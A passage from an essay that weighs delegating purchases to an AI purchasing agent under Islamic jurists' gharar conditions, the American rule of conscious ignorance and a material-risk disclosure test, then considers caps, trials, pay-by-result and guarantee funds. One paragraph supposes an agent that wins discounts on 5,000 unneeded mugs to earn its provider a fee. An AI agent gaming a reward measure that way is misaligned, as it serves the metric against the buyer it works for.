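- **Drafting:** The agent prepares each order, and nothing goes out until she approves it.
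- **Capped payment:** The agent reorders listed goods from six suppliers she has used for years. It may spend up to $2,000 per order, from a separate account that holds $25,000 each month.
- **Open mandate:** The agent finds suppliers, negotiates terms and commits money from the operating account, with instructions to get the best deals it can.

The table applies the jurists' conditions and two other standards. Under the American rule of conscious ignorance, a person who knowingly proceeds without a fact bears the risk of not knowing it. Under the test of material risk, a provider should disclose what would matter to the other person's decision.

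| Delegation | Jurists' conditions | Conscious ignorance | Material risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Valid | She bears the cost of bad drafts she approves | Provider should say what a draft may leave out |
| Capped payment | Probably valid | She bears errors within the limits | Provider should disclose known faults, such as duplicate orders |
| Open mandate | Schools divided, and excessive gharar by Almajid's test | She probably bears even very large losses | Provider should disclose any known danger of ruin and mention safer versions |

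Drafting passes all three tests. The importer makes each purchase herself and can see the price, quantity and supplier, so it doesn't matter whether software can consent for her. She might still approve bad orders, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, and those orders would then count as authorized by her.

Capped payment falls partly on each side of Almajid's threshold, because the agent acts alone but within limits. He rejected autonomous purchases because the user would not know the price, description and delivery time. Here she has fixed the goods and the maximum price. She should also set a delivery deadline, because he reports that jurists agreed an unknown delivery time makes a sale invalid. With a deadline, the mandate is specific enough for the Hanafis and does not have the unlimited scope that Shafi'is and Hanbalis rejected.

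The separate account protects her more than the limit on each order does. An agent that spent $2,000 on each of 33 orders could lose $66,000 in a month without exceeding the limit. With the account, it can spend at most $25,000, and some of that money will have bought goods she can sell.

The tests can still give different results when payment is capped. If the provider knew about duplicate orders and said nothing, she would have a complaint against it under the test of material risk. But an American court applying the doctrine of conscious ignorance might leave her with the loss, unless an exception to the rule on silence applied.

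The argument from gharar is strongest against the open mandate. A Hanbali could object that the agent may commit the principal to more than she can pay, and a Shafi'i could object that nobody can say what the mandate covers. Need would not excuse the mandate, because one with capped payments would meet most of the same need. But Hanafis and Malikis might uphold it and exclude only its most dangerous powers, such as giving away the firm's property. The result of al-Baji's test is also uncertain, because some people would call the arrangement a gamble with the firm's account and others would call it a purchasing service.

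Conscious ignorance supports the opposite conclusion, because the importer realized how little she knew. The result under the material risk test depends on what the provider told her. If the provider explained the risk of a ruinous loss and offered her the capped version, she can still make an informed choice to take the open mandate, though the stricter jurists would still reject that mandate.

Their verdict could leave the importer's suppliers with losses. Almajid describes a rule that lets people ratify an act that someone else did for them without authority, which makes it valid. If the importer's mandate were void, she might ratify the good purchases and reject the bad ones. A secular version of the limit should therefore govern only her contract with the provider. Her contracts with suppliers would stay under rules such as UNCITRAL's, which protect a supplier who had no reason to suspect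 a mistake.

### What a cap, a trial or payment by result would change

To make the open mandate safe, a cap would have to cover commitments as well as payments. Otherwise, an agent that negotiates could sign a two-year contract for $300,000 worth of mugs with nothing due this month. The broader cap would address the Hanbali worry about debts she cannot pay, though a Shafi'i might still want a list of what the agent may buy. Under conscious ignorance, she would still bear the losses, but they would be smaller. The provider would still have to disclose material faults that can occur within the cap.

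A trial period would let the importer leave after seeing the agent work. Salih, in *The Impact of Contracting through an Intelligent Agent*, studies a buyer's rights to cancel under an agreed trial, after inspecting the goods, or because of deception. Salih is partly concerned that no person may have had an accurate view of the goods when the software made the contract. Almajid similarly wants the user to be able to reject goods within three days of seeing them. That right would let the importer reject cracked mugs at the supplier's expense, but it would not release her from her subscription.

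A trial of the agent itself would have to last longer than three days, the maximum that Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i allowed, because the agent would place only about three orders in that time. Three good orders rule out only failure rates above 63 percent. About 100 good orders over three months would rule out rates above 3 percent, provided the orders were independent and typical of her later use. A trial could also weaken her position in a dispute, because a court may find that a customer who stayed on knew what she was accepting. The provider should still tell her about rare faults that would probably not appear in 100 orders.

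Paying the provider by result would give it a stake in the agent's work, but the wrong choice of result could reward bad orders. Suppose the provider earns 10 percent of every discount its agent negotiates, and the agent gets a dollar off each of 5,000 mugs the importer does not need. The provider earns $500, and the importer has to pay for the mugs. She would do better to pay the provider a fixed amount for each order that she decides, after delivery, was worth placing. This would reduce her uncertainty about what the fee buys, though she would still owe the supplier for the bad orders.

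The provider could also cover those losses. Saparwadi and colleagues propose that developers guarantee their code and users guarantee the information they enter, with a common fund for losses with no traceable cause. Afridi's criticism of takaful would also apply to this fund, since its members pay in and may get nothing back. She also notes that jurists of all four schools generally did not allow a fee merely for guaranteeing another person's debt. That objection probably would not apply to a provider that compensates customers for its own agent's mistakes, because it is not selling that kind of guarantee. However, the provider would be unlikely to offer unlimited compensation for an open mandate, and might well insist on its own spending cap.
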